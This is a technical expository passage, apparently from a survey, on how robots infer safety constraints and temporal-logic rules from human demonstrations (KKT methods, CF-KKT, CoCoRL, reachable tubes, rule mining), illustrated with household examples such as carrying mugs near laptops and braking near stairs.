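The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables the constraint depends on. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the grid with shapes such as boxes and infers where their edges lie. The robot can then classify a state that nobody visited if the boxes that fit the data all include it or all exclude it.

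In one test, a seven-joint arm had to keep its gripper within limits on three position coordinates and three angles, the kind of constraint that keeps a carried mug from spilling. The method recovered the limits almost exactly from seven computer-generated demonstrations. With five demonstrations by a person in virtual reality, the match was close, but the method slightly overestimated the unsafe region. In a block-pushing task, the method also worked with a simulator in place of equations of motion.

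The guarantee still holds if the program may use more boxes than the true region needs, though the robot then learns less. It fails if there are too few. For a U-shaped region made of three boxes, two boxes still fitted the data after the second demonstration, and the algorithm classified some safe space as unsafe. The robot can't confirm from the data that it has enough boxes, because there may always be a part of the constraint that no demonstration has touched.

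### When the cost is uncertain

All of this requires knowing the exact cost the person was minimising. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, relaxed that requirement by going back to the KKT conditions. They used a solver to find constraint parameters, multipliers and cost weights that together satisfy the conditions for every demonstration. A state is guaranteed safe or unsafe only if every solution, whatever its cost weights, classifies it that way. Using the KKT conditions also removes the need to sample lower-cost trajectories.

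In the desk example, suppose the mug stops at 3 and the robot knows only that the ideal spot lies between 4 and 6. The multiplier is then between 2 and 6, so it is positive and $T=3$ as before. If the ideal spot could be anywhere between 2 and 6, the person may have wanted the mug at 3. The multiplier could then be zero, and the robot learns only that $T$ is at least 3.

Chou and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with two families of possible costs in a two-dimensional world. The first had only 2 unknown weights, but they could be negative, so the person might have been trying to make the path as long as possible, and the robot could learn nothing about the constraint. The second had 20 unknown weights, all positive, and the robot recovered the constraint completely. The range of motives the robot considers possible matters much more than the number of unknown weights. This is fairly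 encouraging for household robots, because in most homes it is safe to assume that people carrying coffee don't prefer long routes.

The KKT conditions also hold for any *locally* optimal trajectory, meaning one that no small change would improve, so a person can demonstrate going left round the table even if going right would be shorter. But the robot can learn at most as much from such a route as it could from the best overall route.

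In one test, a robot bartender with a seven-joint arm had to deliver a drink without spilling it, hitting the bar or crowding the customer. From five demonstrations by a person in virtual reality, the program had to infer 15 numbers, including the edges of the bar top and cabinet, the permitted tilt and the zone around the customer. It took 17 seconds, and the safe and unsafe regions it found matched the true ones. The 2019 sampling method didn't learn that the bar top and cabinet were off limits. The result is impressive for five imperfect demonstrations, especially since the proof doesn't cover imperfect ones, but the team had already told the program that the limits were boxes and which quantities they applied to. Their test of an uncertain cost function on a complicated system, a quadrotor with 23 unknown limits, used computer-generated demonstrations.

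The program also requires the equations of motion in closed form, which is reasonable for an arm in free space but hard to satisfy for a half-full mug or a pan with a loose handle.

### CF-KKT

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, drop both the known equations and the known shape. Their method, Counterfactual KKT or CF-KKT, represents the constraint as a neural network $g(s,a)$, where a positive output means forbidden. It learns this network only from demonstrations that obey the constraint, whereas the offline method ICSDICE also needs a log of possibly unsafe behaviour. The procedure has six steps:

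1. Train a network $\hat f$ on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Train a second network $\hat V$ to estimate how much reward the expert still collects from a given state onwards.
3. Take a stretch of 24 expert steps and make 64 altered copies of its actions by adding random noise.
4. Run the original actions and each altered copy through $\hat f$ from the same starting state. Score each run by its reward over the 24 steps plus $\hat V$ at the end.
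5. Keep the altered runs that score higher than the expert's. These are the counterfactual trajectories, which the method suspects of breaking the constraint.
6. Train $g$ so that its average over each kept run rises above a positive margin, and so that the expert's own steps satisfy an approximate form of the KKT conditions.

The second part of step 6 keeps the network from forbidding everything. For an expert step from $s$ to $s'$, training reduces

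$$\big\|\nabla_{s,a}\big[-r+\lambda g+\nu^{\top}(\hat f-s')\big]\big\|^2+w_p\max(g,0)^2+w_c(\lambda g)^2+w_a|g|$$

The first three terms correspond to conditions in the desk example: the forces balance, the expert stays on the permitted side, and the limit pushes only at the boundary. The extra multipliers $\nu$ account for how the system moves. The last term stops the network from placing every expert step far inside the permitted region, which would leave the boundary undefined. Zhang and colleagues compute $\lambda$ from $g$ instead of solving for it, so that $\lambda$ is small well inside the permitted region and grows towards the boundary.

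### The lemma and its assumption

The case for step 5 rests on a short lemma. Let $V^{*}(s)$ be the most reward anyone can still collect from state $s$ without breaking the constraint, or minus infinity if there is no permitted way to continue. Take any alternative actions over $H$ steps, starting from a state on the expert's path, and let $J$ be their total score. Then

$$J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}r(s_h,a_h)+\gamma^{H}V^{*}(s_H)\;>\;J_{\text{expert}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad g^{*}(s_h,a_h)>0\;\text{ for some }h<H$$

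where $g^{*}$ is the true constraint. The proof is by contradiction. If the alternative broke no limit, one could follow it for $H$ steps and then continue in the best permitted way. The result would be a permitted trajectory that beats the expert, which is impossible if the expert's trajectory is the best permitted one. The term $V^{*}$ is necessary because a short run can earn extra reward by rushing into a position from which it does badly later.

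The lemma therefore needs a *globally* optimal expert, which is more than the KKT conditions require. If a person carries the mug in a slightly wide curve out of habit, a straighter path is safe and scores higher, but CF-KKT would treat it as a violation. The lemma also needs the true dynamics and the true $V^{*}$, and the method has only learned estimates of both. Zhang and colleagues accept that these assumptions won't hold exactly, so they checked the kept runs against the true constraints in five simulated locomotion tasks and found that between 92% and 100% contained a violation.

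The lemma guarantees only one bad step per run, but step 6 raises the average over all 24 steps. In the worst of the five tasks, a quarter of the states in the kept runs were permitted, so the training pushed the network towards forbidding safe states. The altered runs also don't stay very close to the demonstrations. In the locomotion tasks the noise had a standard deviation of 2, but actions were limited to the range from −1 to 1. So well over half of the altered action values would end up at −1 or 1, where the learned model may have seen few examples.

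### Results in simulation

In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (intersection over union) was 0.707 for CF-KKT and 0.425 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE was also given 7,000 steps of possibly unsafe behaviour. For every method, the 15% of positions with the highest scores were marked as unsafe. The comparison therefore shows that CF-KKT put the unsafe region in roughly the right place, but it provides little evidence about whether CF-KKT can infer the region's size.

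The five locomotion tasks do test this. The table gives the average number of violating steps per 1,000-step episode over ten training runs. It also compares the share of benchmark data that is truly safe with the share that CF-KKT allows.

| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE: violating steps | CF-KKT: violating steps | Truly safe | Allowed by CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 77% | 68% |
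| Ant, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 63% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 45% | 24% |
| Cheetah, position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 51% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 26% | 20% |

Violations fell by between 34.6% and 96.8%. The cheetah result is the least certain, because the spread between training runs was larger than the difference between the methods. CF-KKT leaned towards false alarms, allowing less than it should have on every task. The network needed both halves of the training signal. With only the counterfactual runs, it forbade every step in the benchmark data. With only the KKT terms, it allowed too much on four of the five tasks, and for the ant with the speed limit it allowed 99% of the data.

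Fewer violations do not necessarily mean that the network found the constraint. On the joint-speed task, violations fell by 81%, yet the network ranked a random unsafe state above a random safe one only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The policies, unlike the constraint, were trained on data that included unsafe behaviour. The learned constraint may have reduced violations by discarding much of the careless data, which left the policy close to the expert's behaviour. A safety filter would have to rely on the constraint itself, and 62% is far too low for that.

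CF-KKT also uses many demonstrations, about 50 expert episodes for each locomotion task and 30,000 expert steps for each maze. The same team has a variant that works from a single trajectory, but it requires the form of the constraint, with one unknown number, and uses an integer program with learned dynamics. It put the cheetah's rear limit at −2.98, where the true value was −3.0, and recovered a quadcopter's distance from an obstacle exactly. For an ant with the same rear limit of −3.0, it found −2.05. Zhang and colleagues link this error to a demonstration that fitted the optimality conditions poorly. The program has to permit every demonstrated state, so the recorded ant can't have gone further back than −2.05, and the program took the point where it turned round as the limit. The same error would occur in the mug example if the person had stopped at 3 for some other reason. The error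 is at least cautious, whereas ICSDICE, with the same form of constraint, put the limit at −3.99 and would have let the ant go almost a full unit too far.

Zhang and colleagues list several limits of CF-KKT. Someone has to tune the weights of the training terms for each environment. The quality of the counterfactual runs depends on how accurate the learned dynamics are away from the demonstrations. Training on whole trajectories became unstable, so the approximate KKT conditions treat each step separately and can't properly represent a person who slows the mug well before it reaches the laptop. The method also needs a known, differentiable reward. When they replaced it with a learned one, violations on the joint-speed task rose from 15 to 67 steps per episode. That was the better of two learned rewards, and its training used the gradients of the true reward, which a robot that didn't know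 the reward wouldn't have.

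## What safe demonstrations cannot determine

Even if a robot knows the exact reward and has unlimited recordings of flawless demonstrations, it may be unable to tell which constraint a family follows. Some constraints never affect the tasks people demonstrate, and others produce the same behaviour as a strong preference. A constraint on where it is safe to be also often depends on how quickly the demonstrator can stop, which varies between bodies.

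### Limits that no task comes near

If a family mops the middle of the kitchen and wipes the edges with a dry cloth, its recordings look the same whether or not it has a rule against water near sockets. In the KKT conditions, the multiplier on that rule is zero. Under the maximum-entropy model, the recordings provide very little evidence for the rule. If the usual mopping path takes 5 steps and a path past the socket takes 15, forbidding the path past the socket raises the probability of the usual path from 0.99995 to 1. It would take about 15,000 independent recordings to favour the rule by 2 to 1.

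The robot needs the rule as soon as someone asks it to mop right up to the wall, and what it does then depends on the defaults of its learning method. Scobee and Sastry prefer the smallest set of constraints, which is the usual preference according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their method would leave the socket out of the constraints and miss the hazard. The single-task game of Kim and colleagues would forbid the socket, but also every harmless metre of wall.

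### Preferences that look like limits

Most methods assume the reward is known because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) worked out how much ambiguity remains when the robot knows the constraint but not the reward.

The paper's smallest example has two actions, which could be vacuuming and sweeping. Vacuuming is worth 2 points more, so a person who follows the maximum-entropy model would vacuum on 88% of mornings. But the household limits vacuuming to three mornings in four because of the baby's naps, so the person vacuums on exactly 75%.

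An observer who ignores the rule would infer from the 3 to 1 odds that vacuuming is worth $\ln 3\approx 1.1$ points more, which would be exactly right if there were no rule. An observer who knows the rule can conclude only that vacuuming is worth *at least* 1.1 points more, because a person who wanted to vacuum much more would still do it on only 75% of mornings. The difference matters once the baby outgrows the naps. A robot that settled on 1.1 points would keep vacuuming on 75% of mornings, while one that settled on 5 points would vacuum on 99%.

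For the maximum-entropy model, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the rewards consistent with an expert are

$$r\;\in\;\nabla f(\mu_E)\;+\;\mathcal U\;+\;\Big\{\sum_{i\ \text{active}}\xi_i\,\Psi_i\;:\;\xi_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

Here $\mu_E$ is how often the expert takes each action in each state, and $\nabla f(\mu_E)$ is the reward that an observer would infer from those frequencies. The set $\mathcal U$ contains adjustments that only shift reward between moments, without changing which behaviour is best. $\Psi_i$ is the cost function of constraint $i$, and a constraint is active if the expert uses up the constraint's whole budget. For each active constraint, adding a positive multiple of $\Psi_i$ to the reward therefore doesn't change what the expert does.

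They also prove that a learned reward carries over to altered surroundings and arbitrary budgets only if it matches the person's own reward up to an added constant. A robot can learn such a reward by considering only rewards whose features can't imitate the constraint's cost or the adjustments in $\mathcal U$. For example, it could assume that the reward depends on dust and time but never on noise, though someone still has to know that this assumption is true.

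With a single task, a constraint can be indistinguishable from a penalty. In Kim and colleagues' game, the penalty weight $\lambda$ and the constraint $c$ appear only as the product $\lambda c$. If the candidates include every positive multiple of each constraint, $\lambda c$ is itself a candidate, so searching for $\lambda$ and $c$ reduces to searching for one penalty. That is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, with part of the reward already known. In *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) showed that constraint inference and inverse reinforcement learning are equivalent for a broad class of constraint functions. According to a follow-up post, *Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, the simpler method did as well as or better than methods that solve the constrained problem explicitly,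 in tests on simulated robots. A constraint learned from one task may therefore be only a penalty, and it can fail as a penalty does when the task changes.

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, prove that penalties can fail in two ways, and the vacuuming example illustrates both. If a person maximises reward exactly, without the randomness of the maximum-entropy model, a penalised reward can make vacuuming on 75% of mornings optimal only if it rates vacuuming and sweeping equally. But then vacuuming every morning is also optimal, so a robot that maximises this reward may break the rule. The second failure appears when we add another task, preparing for guests, in which vacuuming is worth 5 points more than sweeping instead of 2, and the person still vacuums 75% of the time. The penalty would have to be 2 points for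 the first task and 5 for the second, so no shared penalty explains both, while a shared limit of 75% does.

Demonstrations from several tasks can distinguish a soft constraint from a penalty, but they can't distinguish a hard constraint from a sufficiently large penalty, because both keep people away from the forbidden action in every task.

### The point of no return

For a wheeled robot near the top of a staircase, the failure set contains the states in which the robot has gone over the edge. The failure set's backward reachable tube also includes the states in which the robot is moving too fast to stop before the edge. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube rather than the failure set.

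They begin with a lemma about two experts who maximise the same reward, one required to avoid the failure set and the other the whole tube. Both have the same best policies. An expert who never fails can't have entered the tube, because failure is unavoidable from there, and an expert who avoids the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it. Demonstrations alone therefore can't reveal which set the expert was required to avoid.

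They then prove that one exact round of constraint learning recovers the tube. The proof follows the learning loop:

1. Start with no constraint, and train a policy to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. The bonus gives every state some chance of a visit.
2. Train a classifier to tell this policy's states from the expert's. If $\rho(s)$ is how often each of them visits state $s$, the best classifier gives the score $\hat c(s)=\log\big(\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)/\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)\big)$.
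3. Inside the tube, the expert's frequency is zero, so the score is infinite.
4. Outside the tube, the expert visits every state now and then, because the expert also gets the bonus for randomness. The score there is finite.

The states with an infinite score are then exactly the tube. This last step is the weak one for a household, because it requires demonstrations that cover every safe state, and people don't visit them all. A robot learning from a family would recover the tube plus every place the family never went, including the wall with the socket. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee and suggest pooling several tasks to come closer to it.

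The lemma also seems to have a gap when there are disturbances, such as a slippery floor. The tube then includes states from which only a worst-case disturbance would force a failure, so an expert could pass through one of them without failing.

Their experiment used a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle of radius 1 while disturbances pushed it. An agile version could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5, and a sluggish version by up to 0.7. Expert policies that knew where the obstacle was drove each car between about 200 pairs of start and goal. The team then ran the multi-task game for five rounds and compared the result with the true tube, which a numerical solver had computed on a grid of 8 million points. The sluggish car had the larger tube, and the learned sets resembled the true tubes for both cars. The errors came partly from areas that the 200 tasks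 had hardly covered. Although this is only one simple system, the result may explain why earlier researchers, who often worked with agile robots, took the learned set for the failure set. The two nearly coincide when a robot can stop or turn almost at once.

### Braking in front of a staircase

A robot base that moves at speed $v$ and brakes at rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop. At 1 m/s, a sluggish base that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs 1 metre, and a nimble one that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 25 centimetres. The staircase is in the same place for both, but a limit learned from one base is wrong for the other:

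| Limit learned on | Used by | 60 cm from the stairs at 1 m/s | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sluggish base (keep 1 m away) | Nimble base | Forbidden, though the base could stop with 35 cm to spare | False alarm |
| Nimble base (keep 25 cm away) | Sluggish base | Allowed, though the base can no longer stop | Missed hazard |

If the sluggish base follows the nimble base's limit and brakes only at 25 centimetres, it goes over the edge at 0.87 m/s. Human demonstrators are likely to cause the same error. A person walking at 1 m/s can stop within a step, so a limit learned from people will often be too loose for a robot that needs more distance to stop.

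How much harm this does depends on how the robot uses the limit. A filter that checks only the current state will let the sluggish base drive too close. A planner that models the base's slow braking will predict that the base is about to enter the forbidden 25 centimetres and start braking a metre from the edge. Qadri and colleagues assume such a planner and conclude that a limit learned from a less agile robot makes a more agile one too cautious, as the first row of the table shows.

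They also conclude that a limit from a moderately agile robot makes a sluggish one too cautious, which seems to be a mistake. The sluggish base has to start braking at 1 metre whether it is avoiding the nimble base's tube or the stairs. The same holds whenever the first robot's tube lies inside the second's, because the second robot can stay outside its own tube from any state outside it, and so also stays outside the smaller one.

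To get closer to the failure set, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. With the two bases, this would leave the nimble one's 25 centimetres, so the agility of the most agile demonstrator limits how close the result can get to the failure set. They also suggest expressing constraints in features that don't depend on the robot's dynamics. The KKT methods already partly do this, because they treat the equations of motion as a separate, known condition and usually look only for limits on position.

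### Blending demonstrations with unknown rewards

Lindner and colleagues developed a method, CoCoRL, that doesn't need to know what any demonstrator was trying to achieve. It assumes that every constraint cost is a weighted sum of measured features. The expected cost of a policy $\pi$ is then $\phi_j\cdot\mathbf f(\pi)$, where $\mathbf f(\pi)$ lists the expected feature totals over a trip and $\phi_j$ the unknown weights for constraint $j$. If two policies both stay within a budget, any average of the two does as well. The method has four steps:

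1. For each demonstrated policy, estimate the feature totals by averaging over its recorded trips.
2. Treat these totals as points, and compute their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all of them.
3. Turn each face of the hull into a linear constraint.
4. For a new task, train a policy to earn as much reward as it can within these constraints.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy inside the hull is safe. They also prove that no larger set is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some combination of rewards and constraints fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe. This answers the problem of the socket. Without further evidence, a robot limited to policies that are certain to be safe can use only blends of the demonstrated behavior.

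The drawback is many false alarms. If one family member vacuums on 75% of mornings and another on 50%, the hull covers every rate from 50% to 75%. The robot correctly learns the upper limit without knowing why either person vacuums. But it also learns never to vacuum on fewer than half the mornings, though nobody would mind if it did.

The guarantee also depends on the features. Suppose that half the demonstrators carry coffee round the left of the table and half round the right, and that the only feature is the mug's sideways position. A policy that takes the mug straight over a laptop in the middle has the same average position as the blend of demonstrations, so the hull includes it. The theorem still holds, but its assumption fails here because the cost of wetting the laptop isn't a weighted sum of sideways position. A feature such as "time spent over the laptop" would solve the problem,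 but whoever chose it would already know most of the constraint.

The braking problem affects CoCoRL less because it judges whole trips instead of single states. If one of the features is whether the robot goes over the edge of the stairs, a sluggish base that brakes too late fails the test because its trip ends in a fall.

Estimating the feature totals from recordings weakens the guarantee slightly, and Lindner and colleagues calculate how many trips are enough for a chosen tolerance. With 5 features, 3 constraints, 20 demonstrated policies and a discount factor of 0.9, about 700 trips per policy are enough to limit the overshoot of any budget to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 10, with 95% certainty. Such bounds tend to be pessimistic, but 700 trips for each of 20 tasks is more than a family is likely to record. Lindner and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds and in simulated driving,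 where it learned to drive safely from demonstrations of other routes.

### Choosing the next demonstration

Instead of forbidding whatever lies outside the demonstrations, a robot could request one that fills the gap. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose the start and the goal of the next demonstration so that the path between them is likely to touch the limit where the robot knows least about it. Each round works as follows:

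1. Use the KKT conditions to find the points where the existing demonstrations press against the unknown limit, and the direction in which the limit pushes back.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model that gives a best guess of the constraint everywhere, together with the uncertainty of the guess. Draw several plausible constraints from it.
3. On the edge of each plausible constraint, find the point where the uncertainty is greatest.
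4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted path between them probably touches this point. If the obstacle bulges outwards there, they go on either side of the bulge, so that the path has to bend round it. A second pair covers the case in which the edge curves inwards.
5. Obtain demonstrations between these points and add them to the data.

They compared this with choosing the start and goal at random. The table gives the share of test points that each approach classified wrongly.

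| Simulated system | Chosen demonstrations | Random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, first obstacle | 0.04% | 2.12% |
| Wheeled robot, second obstacle | 0.00% | 0.88% |
| Wheeled robot, third obstacle | 0.44% | 5.08% |
| Quadcopter, hourglass-shaped obstacle | 0.81% | 5.77% |
| Point moving in a plane, rectangular obstacle | 2.38% | 3.08% |

The improvement was large for the curved obstacles and small for the rectangle. Most of the random approach's errors were near the edges of the obstacles, where accuracy matters most to a robot that has to pass close by. The team also tested the method on a physical seven-joint arm with a real obstacle, but gave no accuracy figure because the space of joint positions is too large to sample well. The accuracy figures count missed hazards and false alarms equally. The simulated demonstrations came from a solver that knew the true constraint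 and minimised exactly the cost the learner assumed.

Step 4 would be more complicated with a human demonstrator. In these experiments, the start and goal had to be safe under one plausible constraint, but for one of the points, the model's overall probability of safety had to be only 30%. In a kitchen, the robot might ask someone to start mopping at a spot that is probably dangerous according to its model. The person would presumably refuse, and the refusal would be more informative than any demonstration, but the algorithm has no way to use it.

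### Testing whether the demonstrations suffice

A household that records a dozen trips has no obvious way to tell whether that is enough. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that takes a confidence level, such as 90%, and aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

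A neural network compares each possible trip with every expert trip and produces two numbers, which act as counts of evidence that the trip is acceptable or unacceptable. The method uses these counts to form a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and takes its lower end instead of its mean. If a trip has one count in its favour and none against, the mean estimate is that 67% of people would accept it, but the lower end, at 90% confidence, is only 32%. With 30 counts in favour and none against, the figures are 97% and 93%. The constraint therefore starts out strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate.

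To test whether there are enough demonstrations, someone sets a minimum reward and the robot trains a policy under the strict constraint. If the policy earns less than that, the family records more demonstrations and the robot trains again, until the policy earns enough.

At 70% confidence, the violation rate in training fell below 30% for four of five simulated robots. Every method did badly on the fifth, a pendulum task. For a simulated walking robot at 80% confidence, violations fell below 20% with 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and the reward rose with the number of demonstrations. When Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues raised the confidence in steps from 30% to 90%, violations and reward both fell. The confidence setting therefore works roughly as intended, though they concede that the method can't guarantee zero violations.

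These levels are far too low for some household constraints. Avoiding every state with more than a 0.1% chance of burning the child would require a confidence of about 99.9%, and the highest level they tested was 90%. The test also measures reward on a particular task, so a robot that has learned to mop the middle of the kitchen will pass it without having learned anything about the socket.

### Habits and slips

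Suppose a parent always carries full mugs at least 60 centimetres from the laptop out of habit, although 20 would be enough. CoCoRL's safety guarantee still holds, because it requires only that demonstrators be safe, but the robot copies the 60 centimetres. Lindner and colleagues also prove that the robot eventually achieves the highest reward the true constraint permits, but only if the demonstrators are optimal or deviate from the optimum at random. The parent's habit is neither optimal nor random, so more recordings of the same parent wouldn't help.

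Choosing demonstrations actively can make an algorithm more confident that a habit is a safety constraint. Under the KKT conditions, only a limit can explain the wide curve, so the algorithm places the edge of the forbidden region at 60 centimetres. It then requests a demonstration at another uncertain point along this supposed edge, the parent again keeps 60 centimetres away, and the algorithm becomes more certain of the wrong edge. The confidence-aware method would probably keep reporting that it has too few demonstrations, because no recorded trip resembles a closer pass and the reward stays below target. That report is correct, but only a family member without the habit can provide the missing demonstrations.

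Unsafe demonstrations do more harm. In CoCoRL, if one of the parent's hundred trips carelessly crosses the laptop, it shifts the parent's average a hundredth of the way toward that trip, and the hull stretches to include the shifted average. If a second person always crosses the laptop, that person's average becomes a corner of the hull, and the robot may then cross it too. The confidence-aware method treats every expert trip as acceptable, so a careless one adds support for crossing the laptop, and a higher confidence level only partly offsets this. The active method trains only on points where a path presses against a limit. A trip straight over the laptop has no such points, so the algorithm learns nothing from it, and the robot still relies on the other demonstrations.

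## Learning temporal-logic rules from recorded behaviour

Most of the constraints so far have been regions, such as the space above a laptop or the last metre before a staircase. The rule "turn off the hob before leaving the kitchen" can't be marked on a floor plan, because whether the robot may go through the kitchen doorway depends on what happened at the hob earlier. It becomes a region again if the robot's state records whether the hob is on, because the robot then only has to avoid being outside the kitchen with the hob on. But some rules depend on events that leave no visible trace. A gripper that has just handled raw chicken can look the same as a clean one, so a robot that must wash its gripper before touching the salad has to remember whether it has done so since handling the chicken.

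In the Safety Chip experiment, people wrote rules of this kind, and a program translated them into temporal logic and enforced them. Other programs infer such rules from recordings, a process researchers call rule mining.

### Always, eventually and until

Three operators cover many household rules about order and time:

- *Always* means that a condition holds at every moment, as in "always keep a full mug upright".
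- *Eventually* means that a condition holds at least once before the end, as in "eventually turn off the hob".
- *Until* joins two conditions. The second has to become true at some point, and the first has to hold up to then, as in "stay in the kitchen until the hob is off".

The "until" rule forbids more than leaving early. A robot that stays in the kitchen forever with the hob on also breaks it.

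When the conditions compare a measured quantity with a threshold, a program can calculate by how much a recording satisfies or breaks a rule. This number is the *robustness* value, $\rho$. For the rule "always stay at least 0.5 m from the child", it is the smallest margin at any moment $t$ of the recording:

$$\rho=\min_t\,\big(\text{distance}_t-0.5\big)$$

If the robot must always stay at least 0.5 m away, the robustness is +0.4 when its closest approach is 0.9 m and −0.2 when it is 0.3 m. For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin over time instead of the smallest. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of their two values. This can be misleading when the units differ, because a margin of 0.3 seconds counts as tighter than a margin of 0.4 metres even though the two aren't comparable.

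### Mining a rule

Rule mining has up to four steps:

1. Write a template, which is a rule with blanks for the thresholds.
2. Fill in the blanks so that the rule fits the recordings.
3. Change the structure, for example by adding a condition or replacing "always" with "until", and fit the thresholds again.
4. Rank the candidates by how well they fit and how simple they are, since a long enough rule can describe the recordings exactly and nothing else.

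Template-based methods stop after the second step, so much depends on the person who writes the template. *Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (2026) gives an example with 20 recorded trajectories past an obstacle in a corridor. The mining program, TeLEx, chose the limits of the boxes that the trajectories had to stay in, but the researchers had to write three templates, starting with limits on one coordinate and ending with two boxes, one for each part of the trip.

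### The hot pan

Consider the rule "while holding a hot pan, keep at least $d$ from the child". As a template, it is

$$\text{always}\,\big(\text{holding hot pan}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{distance to child}\ge d\big)$$

Suppose a family has recorded three safe trips with the pan, on which the closest distances to the child were 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 m. All three satisfy the rule that the pan must stay at least $d$ from the child for any $d$ up to 0.9 m, including $d=0$, which forbids nothing. A program needs another criterion to choose among these values. TeLEx uses tightness of fit, which favours 0.9 m here.

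But nobody said that 0.8 m was dangerous. The kitchen may just be large enough that people had no reason to go closer, and a robot that keeps to 0.9 m might refuse to carry the pan through a narrower kitchen where a parent would do it safely. If the family records another safe trip at 0.6 m, the tightest value of $d$ drops to 0.6 m. More safe trips can only lower $d$, so it ends up at the closest distance anyone has come without an accident. That distance is too short if someone once got away with passing the child at 0.2 m.

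A labelled violation gives a lower bound on $d$. If a parent says that a real or simulated trip at 0.4 m was too close, $d$ must be more than 0.4 m and at most 0.6 m. Since a burn is much worse than a detour, the robot should use 0.6 m until it has better evidence.

Now suppose the parent labels a trip at 0.7 m as a violation. No value of $d$ fits both this trip and the safe one at 0.6 m. The label may be a mistake, or the parent may have objected to something else, such as the speed of the pan, in which case the template is wrong. For mistaken labels, *Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that looks for a formula that fits most of the examples instead of all of them.

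### Why structure is harder than thresholds

Once the rule's structure is fixed, the threshold $d$ is easy to find. If a recording satisfies the rule at 0.9 m, it also satisfies the rule at every smaller distance, so a program can use binary search. Finding $d$ to the nearest centimetre between 0 and 2 m takes at most eight tests.

When a rule has two thresholds, making one stricter can mean loosening the other. Suppose the rule is "for $t$ minutes after the pan leaves the hob, keep it at least $d$ from the child". On one safe trip, the pan passes the child at 0.9 m straight away, and on another, it passes at 0.5 m after five minutes. A program that maximises $d$ first gets 0.9 m for less than five minutes, while one that maximises $t$ first gets 0.5 m indefinitely. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) notes that binary search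 has this problem because it implicitly gives one threshold priority over the others.

There are many more possible structures. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) starts its search from the simplest formulas, which apply one temporal operator to one or two conditions. With $k$ measured quantities, there are $6k+8k^2$ of these, or 860 for the 10 quantities in its navigation test, not counting formulas that contain other formulas.

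Many of these structures can fit the same recordings. In the pan example, "always stay 0.6 m from the child" fits the safe trips just as well as the rule about the pan. A robot that learned this broader rule would never hand the child a toy. To reject it, the robot needs a recording of someone coming closer than 0.6 m to the child without a pan, and recordings of people carrying pans won't include one.

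### Learning structure from safe examples

Many methods for learning a rule's structure need examples of both good and bad behaviour. For example, Nenzi, Silvetti and colleagues (2017), in *A Robust Genetic Algorithm for Learning Temporal Specifications from Data*, used trajectories that experts had labelled as regular or anomalous. That works for monitoring ships or patients' breathing, two of their applications, but asking someone to demonstrate the wrong way to carry a hot pan would be dangerous.

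*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) learns rules from acceptable demonstrations alone. The rules combine three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually be complete, and subtasks that must come before others. Each extra clause doubles the probability that the model assigns to a demonstration that satisfies it, on the reasoning that without a rule about the order of two subtasks, people would sometimes do them the other way round. After ten demonstrations that all keep to one order, the data favour the clause by about 1,000 to 1. But the probability also doubles for a clause that people could hardly break if they tried, so the method depends on someone choosing sensible candidate clauses.

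The team tested this on setting a dinner table with up to eight pieces while keeping the wrists away from a centrepiece. With one set of assumptions about the possible orders, the method found the true rule in every case. With looser assumptions and all 71 demonstrations, it also inferred that the fork must go down before the spoon, which people did in all but four. The method tolerates some violations by design, so it can learn a common habit as a rule. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) later extended it to learn from negative examples as well.

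Shah and colleagues gave their program the basic conditions, such as when a wrist is too close, and learned only how they fit together. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learned thresholds and structure together by extending their work on the KKT conditions. Their program generates its own negative examples:

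1. Find the shortest formula that fits all the demonstrations.
2. Search for a trajectory that satisfies this formula but costs clearly less than a demonstration.
3. If there is one, the formula must be missing something that made the demonstrator accept the higher cost. Add the cheaper trajectory as a violation and go back to step 1.
4. If there is none, keep the formula.

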